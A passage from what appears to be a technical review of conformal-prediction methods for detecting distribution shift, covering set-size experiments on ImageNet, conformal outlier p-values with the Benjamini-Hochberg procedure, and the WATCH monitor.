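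An operator can avoid this dilution by starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. As with CUSUM, the guarantee is then on the average time to a false alarm. If each test has a false-alarm probability δ, this average is at least 1/δ observations. A δ of 0.05 guarantees an average of only 20 observations. Guaranteeing 10,000 requires a δ of 0.0001, which also delays true alarms.

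The false-alarm guarantee still holds when labels arrive late or in batches, but the alarm is delayed by at least as long as the labels are. The labelled cases must also be representative of the rest. A lender learns about early defaults long before it knows which loans will be repaid in full, so a test that used outcomes in the order they arrived could greatly overstate the risk. Waiting until each group of loans matures would remove this bias. Other methods estimate risk with few or no new labels, but they require stronger assumptions.

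### Risk tracking on corrupted images

Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean handwritten digits and then gave it corrupted ones in batches of 50. They set the tolerance at a 10-point rise in the error rate and ran each test 50 times. Of the three corruptions they illustrate (blurring, shifting the digit's position, and drawing a zigzag across it), only shifting the position was consistently harmful. They remark that this is arguably the mildest of the three to a human eye, so an operator judging the images by appearance could easily have worried about the wrong corruptions.

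They also tracked coverage on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They calibrated prediction sets on 1,000 images to keep miscoverage at or below 10% with 95% confidence, and used another 1,000 to bound the original miscoverage. They then set a tolerance of 5 percentage points and added fog at three levels of severity. Only the heaviest fog consistently reduced coverage enough to matter. When they calibrated for 5% miscoverage instead, the prediction sets were larger and fog reduced coverage less.

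The two experiments support the distinction between harmful and harmless shifts, but they used artificial corruptions and labels that were available immediately. Coverage can hold while accuracy falls, so an operator who cares about both needs to track accuracy as well as coverage.

### Alarms alongside adaptive methods

Risk tracking should use the fixed baseline sets, because adaptive conformal inference can hide a rise in miscoverage. A martingale is unaffected if adaptation changes only the working level α_t, since the scores and their ranks stay the same. Weighted conformal prediction, however, changes the p-values, and the recent monitor WATCH uses this to avoid alarms on input shifts that reweighting can correct.

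## Image-classification experiments on set size and accuracy

Most experiments on set size under shift use image classifiers and follow the same design. Researchers calibrate prediction sets on ordinary photographs, keep the threshold fixed, and apply it to corrupted or newly collected images. They then compare average set size with accuracy and coverage on each test set.

The photographs usually come from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) set thresholds on half of the ImageNet validation images and tested six classifiers on the other half and on several shifted versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-C contains copies of the validation images with noise, blur, low contrast and other corruptions, each at five levels of severity. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 new photographs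 collected by the original procedure. ImageNet-R contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used network, misclassifies. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A include only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so they also involve a label shift.

Ordered severities let researchers measure how coverage changes as a corruption worsens. With ResNet-50 and LAC sets calibrated for 90% coverage, Kasa and Taylor found that coverage fell from 80.8% at the mildest loss of contrast to 7.3% at the most severe. These results don't measure how often a deployed camera would produce such images. ImageNet-V2 is probably closest to an ordinary change of data source, and even there all six classifiers lost 10 to 13 percentage points of accuracy and LAC coverage fell to about 81%.

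### Thirty corruptions under LAC

*Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) studies how to set thresholds for classes that have no calibration data. Its supplement includes a stress test with 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severities 3 and 5. The test uses LAC with a 90% coverage target and a threshold calibrated on clean images. The table gives some of the results.

| Images | Coverage | Average size | Empty sets |
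|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.1% | 1.21 | at most 9.9% |
| Brightness, severity 3 | 84.1% | 1.35 | 6.3% |
| Contrast, severity 3 | 60.0% | 1.30 | 17.1% |
| Contrast, severity 5 | 5.3% | 0.32 | 75.7% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | 50.9% | 1.27 | 20.1% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 5 | 9.6% | 0.64 | 54.5% |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 51.2% | 1.21 | 23.6% |
| Elastic distortion, severity 5 | 26.4% | 1.42 | 16.4% |

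The clean values for coverage and set size come from the paper's main ImageNet experiment, because the stress test has no row for clean images. Coverage on clean images limits how many of them can have empty sets, since an empty set always misses the true label.

Motion blur at severity 3 left the average set size at its clean value, while coverage fell by almost 40 percentage points. In 14 of the 30 conditions, average size stayed within 10% of the clean value of 1.21, and coverage in those conditions ranged from 33% to 60%. Average size changed little because two opposite changes cancelled out. Under Gaussian noise at severity 3, for example, many more sets were empty, but the non-empty sets contained 1.58 labels on average, compared with at most 1.34 on clean images.

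Across all 30 conditions, coverage has a rank correlation of −0.92 with the share of empty sets and +0.86 with average set size. Coverage therefore tended to be worse when sets were smaller, and monitoring only for larger sets would have missed the most severe failures. The main exception is elastic distortion at severity 5, which had the largest average set size in the table and relatively few empty sets, but only 26.4% coverage.

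Octadion and colleagues do not state which classes these columns pool, and the choice affects how much an operator can learn from the empty sets. They withhold the calibration data of 300 randomly chosen classes and report results for those classes separately. If the size column counts only labels from those 300, sets over all 1,000 classes would be larger and fewer would be empty.

This seems to be what happened. On brightness at severity 3, the sets contained about 0.50 wrong labels on average (a mean set size of 1.345 minus coverage of 0.841). If those came from 300 random classes, sets over all 1,000 would contain about 1.68 wrong labels, or 2.52 labels in total. Kasa and Taylor's ResNet-50 also averaged 2.52 labels over the five brightness severities, and its coverage at severity 3 was 84.0%.

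By the same calculation, sets over all classes would average about 3.0 labels under Gaussian noise at severity 3 and 1.9 at severity 5, compared with Kasa and Taylor's clean average of 2.05 for ResNet-50. Average size would then rise at first and return to roughly its clean level by the time coverage was below 10%, so it would be no more useful to an operator who monitors it. Under contrast corruption at severity 5, sets would average about 0.9 labels, so some must be empty, but perhaps far fewer than 75.7%. Empty sets would still be a warning, though probably a weaker one than the published column suggests.

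### Experiments in which sets grow

Kasa and Taylor concluded that prediction sets grow under distribution shift, but their results support this better for some scores than for others. Besides LAC and APS, they tested regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), a method that adds a penalty to the APS score of every label ranked below a chosen position. For transformers, a newer type of network than ResNet, they set the penalty at 0.1 for each place below second. With a threshold of 1, for example, a RAPS set could contain at most 11 labels, whereas an APS set can contain hundreds.

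The table shows their results for ViT-B, the most accurate of the six classifiers on clean images. The cells for each score give coverage followed by average set size, and the corruption rows are averages over five severities.

| Images | Accuracy | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.6% | 90.0%, 1.19 | 90.0%, 4.6 | 89.9%, 1.54 |
| Brightness | 79.3% | 85.6%, 1.22 | 89.9%, 8.3 | 87.8%, 1.78 |
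| ImageNet-V2 | 74.0% | 80.5%, 1.22 | 87.7%, 9.1 | 84.3%, 1.89 |
| Gaussian noise | 67.4% | 72.8%, 1.16 | 91.2%, 34.1 | 81.7%, 2.65 |
| Motion blur | 66.6% | 71.8%, 1.16 | 89.4%, 27.1 | 80.1%, 2.56 |
| Contrast | 65.1% | 68.2%, 1.04 | 91.3%, 82.5 | 79.4%, 3.20 |
| ImageNet-R | 56.8% | 58.1%, 0.95 | 83.6%, 27.5 | 67.9%, 3.20 |
| ImageNet-A | 43.1% | 48.6%, 1.20 | 80.3%, 16.4 | 63.6%, 3.13 |

LAC set size was almost useless as an indicator here. It averaged 1.19 on clean images and 1.16 under motion blur, where accuracy was 18 points lower. Its average of 0.95 on ImageNet-R means that at least 5% of those sets were empty. Sets on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A may have been limited to those datasets' 200 classes, in which case their sizes are not directly comparable with the clean ones. RAPS sets roughly doubled in size on the harder test sets.

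APS sets grew the most, but their size did not reflect how much accuracy fell. They were three times larger under contrast than under motion blur, although accuracy was almost the same. The extra labels kept APS coverage near its target on all four corruptions, so larger APS sets indicated lost accuracy rather than lost coverage. In an extreme case, another transformer, DeiT-B, lost 11 points of accuracy under contrast, while its APS sets grew from 12 labels to 216 and their coverage rose to 98.4%.

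Across the six classifiers and seven shifted test sets, the average prediction set was larger than on clean images in 40 of 42 cases under APS, 36 under RAPS and 33 under LAC. An operator also needs to know whether larger increases in set size go with larger losses of accuracy. The next table gives the rank correlation between average set size and lost accuracy, calculated from Kasa and Taylor's results for the clean images and the seven shifts. A value of 1 means the eight test sets fall in the same order by average set size as by lost accuracy, and a negative value means prediction sets tended to shrink as accuracy fell.

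| Classifier | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| DeiT-S | 0.49 | −0.17 | 0.98 |
| DeiT-B | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| ViT-S | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| ViT-B | −0.51 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

These correlations are rough because each uses only eight test sets. RAPS set size tracked accuracy well for the four transformers, and LAC set size did so only for the two ResNets. Without ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, whose set sizes may not be comparable, the APS correlations rise to between 0.71 and 1.00, and DeiT-S's LAC correlation rises to 0.99. LAC set size still tracks accuracy poorly for the other three transformers.

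The difference under LAC probably comes from how close each classifier's accuracy is to the coverage target. ViT-B's top guess is right 84.6% of the time, so LAC can reach 90% coverage with a high probability threshold and few second labels. A less confident prediction may then fall below the threshold, leaving an empty set. ResNet-50's top guess is right 76.1% of the time, so its threshold must be lower, and a less confident prediction more often gains a label. If this explanation is correct, average LAC set size becomes a less useful indicator of shift as classifiers improve, at least at a 90% target.

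With the ResNets, RAPS sets sometimes shrank unexpectedly when accuracy fell. On ImageNet-V2, ResNet-50's average RAPS set shrank from 3.78 labels to 2.25 while accuracy fell by 13 points. When Kasa and Taylor tested images with a translucent watermark, RAPS sets were also smaller than on clean images, even though the watermark cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 49%. The penalty setting was much weaker for the ResNets than for the transformers, which may partly explain these results. An operator would need to test a particular combination of model and penalty before relying on it.

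*Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) later reported the same result for APS with foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on broad collections of data. The researchers calibrated on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and a set of sketches. APS sets grew the most as the images became harder, and they met or nearly met the coverage target on every test set. RAPS behaved much like LAC, with smaller sets and lower coverage. The researchers attribute this to the RAPS penalty, which keeps sets from growing enough to compensate for the shift.

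Set size can also distinguish reliable from unreliable images when coverage holds. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports experiments on a mix of original and corrupted images from CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. All the methods it compares kept 90% coverage, and the ones it proposes gave larger sets to less reliable images. For such methods, set size would be more informative than overall coverage, which stays at its target.

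### Rare classes

Kasa and Taylor also ran experiments on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs in which 80% of the species account for 11% of the images. The calibration and test images had the same imbalance, so these experiments did not test shift. But they reported averages over images and over species. The average over species is what an operator would see if every species became equally common while its photographs stayed the same. The table compares the two averages for DeiT-B.

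| Score | Coverage, original mix | Coverage, equal mix | Size, original mix | Size, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 89.8% | 54.1% | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| APS | 90.0% | 71.3% | 4.70 | 18.30 |
| RAPS | 90.1% | 60.3% | 1.68 | 2.64 |

Complete equalisation is unrealistic, but a survey that moved to a region with many rare species would shift the mix in that direction. The average LAC set would gain only 0.2 labels while coverage fell by 36 points. APS and RAPS sets would grow much more, so they give a clearer warning here, although they would not preserve coverage either.

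### Changes in size without a change in data

Average set size also depends on how the model computes its probabilities. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax. It doesn't change which label ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. When Fillioux and colleagues divided DINOv2-B's raw outputs by 1.1 and recalibrated, its average APS set on ordinary ImageNet images grew from 7.5 labels to 10.5, while its average LAC set stayed at 1.36. An operator who compared APS sizes from before and after such an update could mistake the increase for a substantial distribution shift.

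Set sizes are also hard to compare across models. Fillioux and colleagues found that a transformer trained only on labelled ImageNet images had 76.1% accuracy and APS sets of 38.8 labels. A transformer from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, had a lower accuracy of 72.0% but smaller APS sets of 9.5 labels.

Test-time augmentation reduces the average set size. It runs the classifier on several altered copies of each image, such as mirrored or cropped ones, and combines the predictions. In *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025) learned how to weight these predictions from a separate part of the labelled data. With ResNet-50, RAPS and a 99% coverage target, the average set on clean images shrank from 37.8 labels to 31.2, while accuracy rose by only one point.

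Most of the reduction in set size came from labels far down the ranking. For example, the true label might move from 200th place to 100th, which lets RAPS reach its coverage target with fewer wrong labels. The top guess had become correct for only 3% of the images whose sets shrank. Set size can therefore reflect changes in the ranking that don't affect accuracy.

Shanmugam and colleagues then tested four ImageNet-C corruptions without changing the threshold. Their sets were 14% smaller on average than ordinary RAPS sets, with no additional loss of coverage. Both methods still fell short of the coverage target on corrupted images. The smaller sets reflected only a better way of combining predictions, so they were not evidence of a milder shift.

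Set sizes for individual images are much less stable than the average. Mirroring every ImageNet photograph changed the size of 75% of the sets at a 99% coverage target, although mirroring does not change the correct label. A single large set is therefore weak evidence of distribution shift.

### Choosing a score, a target and a summary

Across Kasa and Taylor's eight test sets, RAPS with a transformer gave the average set size that best tracked accuracy. APS is more sensitive, but small probabilities can affect it so strongly that the size of an increase means little. For instance, DeiT-B's APS sets averaged 216 labels under contrast but only 43 under motion blur, even though its accuracy was 10 points lower under motion blur. LAC's average set size is a reasonable indicator only when the coverage target is well above the model's accuracy.

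A stricter target can therefore make LAC more useful. In a separate experiment with a 99% target, Kasa and Taylor retrained the final layer of a ResNet-50 and measured LAC sets on ImageNet-V2. Average set size rose 58%, from 32.2 labels to 50.8, while accuracy fell by 12 points. At a 90% target, ResNet-50's LAC sets had grown by only 20% on the same images. The same calibration set can supply both thresholds, so an operator could give users the 90% sets and use the 99% sets only for monitoring.

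Average set size depends more on which calibration set is used when the coverage target is higher. Shanmugam and colleagues found that average RAPS set size on clean images varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about 6% at a 99% target and 3% at a 90% target. As with coverage, measuring a baseline on clean images with the same threshold avoids most of this variation.

Average set size can grow less when there are few classes. In the earlier three-label example, the LAC average fell as uncertainty rose, and the APS average could not exceed three. Most of the experiments described here used about 1,000 classes, so they provide little evidence about a diagnostic model that chooses among four diseases.

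Miscoverage is at least the share of empty sets, whatever kind of shift has occurred. If 20% of recent LAC sets are empty, coverage on recent inputs is at most 80%. It may be much lower, as it was under elastic distortion. This bound is less useful at strict coverage targets. An average of 32 labels under LAC implies a probability cut-off of about 0.03 or lower, so a set is empty only if no label reaches that level.

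The share of singletons, sets with exactly one label, can reveal changes in set size that cancel out in the average. Suppose all sets start as singletons, and after a shift 25% are empty, 50% contain one label and 25% contain two. The average is still one label, but the share of singletons has halved. A histogram of set sizes would show both the drop in singletons and the rise in empty sets. *Engineering Uncertainty Representations to Monitor Distribution Shifts* proposes a more local summary for unlabelled data, using a decision tree fitted to conformal results to show the regions of the input space where the model is uncertain.

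Recording two scores takes little extra computation because they use the same model outputs. Under motion blur, ViT-B's average RAPS set grew by two-thirds while its average LAC set hardly changed. But Kasa and Taylor did not compare either average with the classifier's mean confidence in its top label, which an operator can compute without a calibration set. Their results therefore don't show that set size predicts accuracy better than this simpler measure.

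All these summaries assume a fixed threshold. *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) uses unlabelled images to adjust prediction sets, which also changes their sizes. When labels are available, online methods can adjust the threshold as images arrive. In the image streams of *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023), the set sizes from such methods followed changes in the best fixed size, some more slowly than others. A rise in set size under these methods partly reflects earlier misses, as it does in adaptive conformal inference.

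## Outlier-detection experiments with conformal p-values for single inputs

An operator can also examine inputs one at a time and ask whether each could plausibly have come from the calibration distribution. The p-value for this has the same form as the one for a candidate label, but it uses a score s(x) of the input alone, such as the distance to the nearest training example. With n calibration inputs, it is

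p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s(x)) / (n+1)

An operator who flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less will flag, on average, at most 5% of inputs from the calibration distribution, but there is no guarantee about how many outliers they will flag. A score made of random noise would meet the same 5% limit and catch only about 5% of outliers.

### Many inputs at once

Suppose 20 of 1,000 new inputs are outliers. At a p-value threshold of 0.05, about 49 of the 980 ordinary inputs are flagged, so even if all 20 outliers are flagged too, 71% of the flags are false. The false discovery rate is the expected share of ordinary inputs among those flagged, counted as zero when nothing is flagged.

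The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate to a target α. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. With ten inputs and a 10% target, the cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 0.10. If the smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.013, 0.034 and 0.038 and the rest exceed 0.2, the procedure flags four inputs. It flags the third, even though 0.034 is above the cut-off of 0.03, because the fourth p-value is below its cut-off of 0.04.

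A small calibration set can leave the procedure unable to detect outliers. With 99 calibration inputs, no p-value can be lower than 0.01. For 1,000 new inputs and a 10% target, the k-th cut-off is 0.0001k, which reaches 0.01 only at k = 100. The procedure therefore flags nothing unless at least 100 inputs have a p-value of 0.01, or at least 200 have one of 0.02 or lower, and so on. If 60 outliers score above every calibration input, and about nine ordinary inputs do so by chance, the procedure flags nothing. With 999 calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, and ten inputs at that value would be enough.

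### One calibration set behind every p-value

P-values that share a calibration set are dependent, because a set that happens to contain few high scores makes them all too low. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that the correlation between the p-values of two ordinary inputs is 1/(n+2), where n is the number of calibration inputs. This correlation is only about 0.001 when n is 1,000, but its effect accumulates over many inputs.

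Fisher's method, which combines p-values by adding their logarithms, fails for this reason. If there are three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, and both numbers are large, a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is about 72% or higher. Bates and colleagues derive a corrected version of the method for large samples.

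The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs no adjustment for the dependence between conformal p-values. It remains valid when p-values tend to rise and fall together in a particular way, and Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values do. The false discovery rate is at most α times the share of ordinary inputs, so a 10% target gives at most 9% when nine in ten inputs are ordinary. They also prove that the rate stays at or below α with Storey's correction, which estimates the share of ordinary inputs and uses the estimate to flag more inputs.

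Like the coverage guarantee, these guarantees hold on average over possible calibration sets. For operators who have only one calibration set, Bates and colleagues propose a calibration-conditional adjustment. It uses ceilings b_1 ≤ … ≤ b_n, chosen so that n sorted uniform random numbers all stay below their ceilings with, say, 90% probability. The adjustment replaces a p-value of i/(n+1) with b_i. For at least 90% of calibration sets, the adjusted p-values are then valid at every threshold simultaneously. They are also independent once the calibration set is fixed, so an operator can combine them with Fisher's method.

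With 1,000 calibration inputs, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. In a batch of 1,000 with a 10% target, the procedure can then flag inputs only if it flags at least 46 of them, instead of at least 10.

### Results on tabular data

Bates and colleagues tested both kinds of p-value on seven public datasets with known outliers. They scored inputs with an isolation forest, which rates an input as more unusual the fewer random splits it takes to separate it from the rest of the data. They used up to 2,000 calibration inputs and test sets with 10% outliers, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with Storey's correction and a target false discovery rate of 20%. The table gives the 90th percentile of the false discovery rate across random calibration splits, and the average share of outliers found.

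| Dataset | False discoveries, standard | Outliers found, standard | False discoveries, adjusted | Outliers found, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 98.1% | 19.8% | 98.0% |
| KDDCup99 (network intrusions) | 23.0% | 75.4% | 16.8% | 68.4% |
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 67.9% | 20.2% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 41.7% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 5.9% |
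| Cover (forest types) | 29.7% | 1.2% | 14.8% | 0.6% |
| ALOI (object images) | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over splits, the standard false discovery rate never exceeded 20.2%, but the share of outliers found ranged from none to 98%. An operator who knew only that the guarantee held could not tell what share had been found. The adjustment removed few detections on Shuttle but more than three-quarters of them on Digits.

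*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents nonconform, a software package that implements these methods. In its demonstration on the Shuttle dataset, with an isolation forest, 1,000 calibration inputs and a 20% target, 18% of the flags were false and the procedure found 99% of the outliers. This agrees with the earlier result, but Shuttle was the easiest of the seven datasets, so it is weak evidence about harder problems.

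The package can calibrate a detector already in use if the operator has ordinary inputs that the detector has not seen. It can also reuse training data for calibration through cross-validation or resampling, which lowers the smallest possible p-value but weakens the exact guarantee. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that some popular detectors are unsuitable because they do not apply a fixed scoring function after training, so their calibration scores are not comparable with new scores.

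### Images and sound

For images, the difficulty is finding a score that separates familiar from unfamiliar content. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on ordinary images to recognise how they had been rotated, scaled or distorted. The network should make larger errors on unfamiliar images, so the score is its total error over several random transformations.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and five other datasets as the outliers. The table gives the share of outliers detected when 10% of ordinary images are wrongly flagged. The comparison method flags images on which a standard classifier has low confidence in its top label.

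| Strange images | Top-label confidence | iDECODe, 1 transformation | iDECODe, 5 | iDECODe, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 55.7% | 84.1% | 93.8% | 97.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 66.1% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 67.5% |
| ImageNet | 59.1% | 60.7% | 70.3% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.5% | 43.8% | 48.7% | 51.2% |
| Places365 (places) | 52.8% | 88.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Using more transformations improved detection on every collection with room for improvement. The conformal step, which converts scores to p-values, did not improve detection. With one transformation, the raw score detected 84.2% of the house numbers and the p-values detected 84.1%. This is expected, because the conversion preserves the order of the scores and only makes their false-flag rate known.

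CIFAR-100, the collection most like CIFAR-10, was the hardest to detect. iDECODe's small lead there also depends on the chosen false-flag rate. Its AUROC, the probability that a random strange input scores higher than a random ordinary one, was 80%, compared with 83% for top-label confidence. On recordings of everyday sounds, iDECODe's average AUROC was only 60%, when random guessing would give 50%, although the false-flag guarantee is the same as for images.

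### Time series

A single video frame can't reveal that a camera is stuck or that a car is skidding. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) therefore scored windows of 16 consecutive frames. Its network learned to recognise whether a window had been sped up, shuffled, reversed or left unchanged. For each new window, CODiT computed 20 p-values, one per random transformation, and combined them with Fisher's method.

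In simulated drives that began in clear weather, CODiT's AUROC was 99.7% for fog, 96.7% for snow and 98.9% for darkness. It detected darkness after an average of 1.4 windows, while three earlier detectors took between 4 and 85. One of those detectors was slightly better than CODiT on snow.

CODiT also distinguished the walking patterns of healthy people from those of patients with neurological diseases, with an AUROC of 84–87% depending on the window length. For amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, it did worse than a simple baseline at the shortest window length. The test set included only five healthy people, so these figures are uncertain.

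The proof of CODiT's false-flag limit treats the 20 p-values as independent. That assumption is doubtful, because an ordinary but unusual window could score highly under every transformation. In the extreme case of 20 identical p-values, a 5% test would flag about 25% of ordinary windows. In a check by Kaur and colleagues with five p-values per window, the average false-flag rate matched the chosen level, so the dependence apparently did little harm there. They also note that a guarantee for a whole sequence of windows would require a new calibration set for each window, which is too slow for real-time use.

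### Outliers after a known covariate shift

If the population has changed in a known way, an operator may want to flag only inputs that are unusual for the new population. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) replaces the counts in the p-value with sums of likelihood ratios, the same weights that weighted conformal prediction uses. A single weighted p-value keeps its false-flag guarantee if the weights are correct.

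However, the proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does not apply when the p-values are weighted. A p-value can be small because of which calibration inputs have large weights, and the same weights can make another input's p-value larger. Jin and Candès construct a case where the required positive dependence fails. Their alternative, weighted conformalized selection, calculates a separate cut-off for each input from auxiliary p-values of the others. With correct weights, it controls the false discovery rate exactly. If the estimated weights could be wrong by a factor of up to 1.2, the limit on the false discovery rate rises from the 10% target to about 14.4%.

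The researchers tested the method on records of 41,188 marketing calls by a bank, treating the 4,640 successful calls as outliers. The test calls included more people who were older, married, educated or housed, and the researchers knew the weights because they had created this shift. The method kept the false discovery rate at or below its target. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with weighted p-values made almost the same decisions, differing on at most five of about 3,700 calls. A detector trained without successful calls found far fewer of them than a classifier trained on both successful and unsuccessful calls.

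They also used the method to select promising molecules from a drug library where earlier screening had favoured certain compounds. It again kept false discoveries within the target, apart from random variation. These results support the method when the weights are known, which is seldom the case for a deployed model.

### Flags, errors and empty prediction sets

The model may still be right on a flagged input. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is right on 95% of ordinary images and a detector flags 10% of them. Even if the detector flags every misclassified image, the classifier is right on half of the flagged images.

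Unflagged inputs can still be misclassified. A CIFAR-10 classifier would mislabel nearly all CIFAR-100 images because the two datasets have different categories, yet about half of these images were not flagged.

An empty LAC prediction set can also flag an input as unusual, with the classifier's confidence in its top label as the score. An empty set never contains the true label, so on average at most a share α of ordinary inputs produce one. The top-label column in the iDECODe table shows roughly what share of strange images empty sets would detect if 10% of ordinary images produced empty sets. At a 90% coverage target, usually fewer than 10% do, because some non-empty sets also miss the true label, so empty sets would detect fewer strange images than the column shows.

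Empty sets also don't reliably distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. The blurred photograph that might show any of four animals gets an empty set, but a photograph of a bicycle gets the set {dog} if the classifier is 97% sure that it shows a dog. A separate score could be used to flag the bicycle as unfamiliar, though this would require building and calibrating another model. Empty sets require no extra model, but they can be used to flag unfamiliar inputs only under LAC, not under APS.

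### From single flags to the population

One small p-value is weak evidence of distribution shift, since ordinary inputs also produce small p-values at a known rate. A batch with a higher rate of small p-values is much stronger evidence. Suppose a detector uses 1,000 calibration inputs and flags any input with a p-value of 0.05 or less. In a batch of 1,000 ordinary inputs, it will flag about 50, with a standard deviation of about 10, so 80 flags would be very unusual. If the detector still flags ordinary inputs at a rate of 5%, at least 3% of the batch with 80 flags must be outliers.

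About half of the variance in this example comes from the calibration set, and larger batches do not reduce that part. For 10,000 ordinary inputs, the expected number of flags is 500 and the standard deviation is about 72, compared with 22 if the flags were independent. A count of 580 is therefore unremarkable unless the operator has measured the detector's actual flag rate on a large fresh sample of ordinary inputs.

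Pooling can also reveal a change when the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags nothing. In the example with 99 calibration inputs, about 69 of the 1,000 new inputs had the smallest possible p-value, too few for the procedure to flag any of them. But if all 1,000 were ordinary, a count that high would occur only about once in 800 batches. The operator would have good evidence that the population had changed but could not say with confidence which inputs were responsible.

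Bates and colleagues tested pooling by combining the p-values in each batch with Fisher's method. They modeled the batches on their simulation, with ten inputs per batch and outliers making up half of each contaminated batch. With standard p-values and a 10% target, they detected 96.8% of contaminated batches on Digits, compared with 41.7% of single outliers at the looser 20% target. On Mammography the figures were 59.9% and 17.6%. On ALOI, where the score barely distinguished outliers from ordinary inputs, pooling detected only 0.1% of contaminated batches.

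Hennhöfer and colleagues similarly treat an isolated small p-value as a possible passing anomaly and a sustained run of small p-values as a sign of lasting change, which conformal test martingales can detect as the inputs arrive. Like other signals that use no labels, batch tests and martingales on these p-values cannot show whether the model's predictions have become worse.

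## Experiments with monitors that adapt and raise alarms

An adaptive method can restore coverage without anyone noticing the drift, and a conformal test martingale can raise an alarm over a harmless change. Some newer monitors try to avoid both problems by adapting the prediction sets while adaptation works and raising an alarm when it fails.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, illustrate the aim with a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If a hospital starts treating more young adults, the monitor should adapt without raising an alarm, because the training data include many young adults and their risk is easier to predict. It should raise an alarm if the patients become much older than those in the training data, or if a new microbial strain makes sepsis more severe in children.

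### How WATCH works

WATCH runs a martingale on weighted conformal p-values, which use likelihood-ratio weights instead of counts. Without ties,

p = (total weight of higher scores + θ · weight of the new example) / total weight

where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. Take the earlier children's hospital, where each of the 50 infants in the calibration set has a weight of 18.1 and each of the 950 adults a weight of 0.1. Suppose 10 infants and 40 adults have higher scores than a new infant. Without weighting, the p-value is about 0.05, which looks unusual. With weighting it is between 0.18 and 0.20, because most patients are now infants and a fifth of the calibration infants scored higher.

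The main martingale bets against the uniformity of these p-values. Its null hypothesis is that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed and that the estimated likelihood ratio is right. An alarm is evidence that at least one of these is false.

A separate input martingale triggers adaptation when it passes a preset threshold. It needs no labels because it scores each input by the distance to its nearest neighbours. Before that, WATCH weights all calibration examples equally. Afterwards, it keeps the calibration set fixed and estimates the likelihood ratio with a classifier, updating the estimate after each observation. It uses the resulting weights in both the main martingale and the prediction sets.

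An input unlike anything in the calibration set can have most of the total weight. If it has 90%, its p-value is 0.9θ plus at most 0.1, which is close to uniform however large the model's error. Its prediction set also contains every possible answer, so it always includes the correct one. Without an adjustment, an extreme covariate shift would therefore produce almost no evidence. WATCH sets θ to 0 whenever a prediction set contains every answer. In the example, this reduces the p-value to at most 0.1, so the main martingale can grow.

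WATCH also limits the loss of capital in quiet periods. It averages five versions of the Simple Jumper, one of which divides its capital equally between its three bets after every observation. The payoffs of those bets always average 1, so this version keeps its fifth of the starting capital. The martingale therefore never falls below 0.2 and needs to grow by a factor of at most 500 to reach 100, however long the quiet period lasts.

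### Diagnosing the cause

Together, the two martingales suggest a cause for an alarm.

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No shift detected |
| Alarm | Quiet | Covariate shift that weighting can correct |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift |

The last two diagnoses need different responses, because after an extreme covariate shift an operator mainly needs labelled examples of the new kind of input, while after a concept shift the old labels may be misleading.

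The diagnosis is least reliable when both martingales raise an alarm. If higher interest rates change both who applies for loans and who repays them, the table gives "extreme covariate shift", although the lender's old repayment records are also out of date. The opposite mistake can happen if the nearest-neighbour score misses a change in the inputs, because the main alarm would then look like a concept shift.

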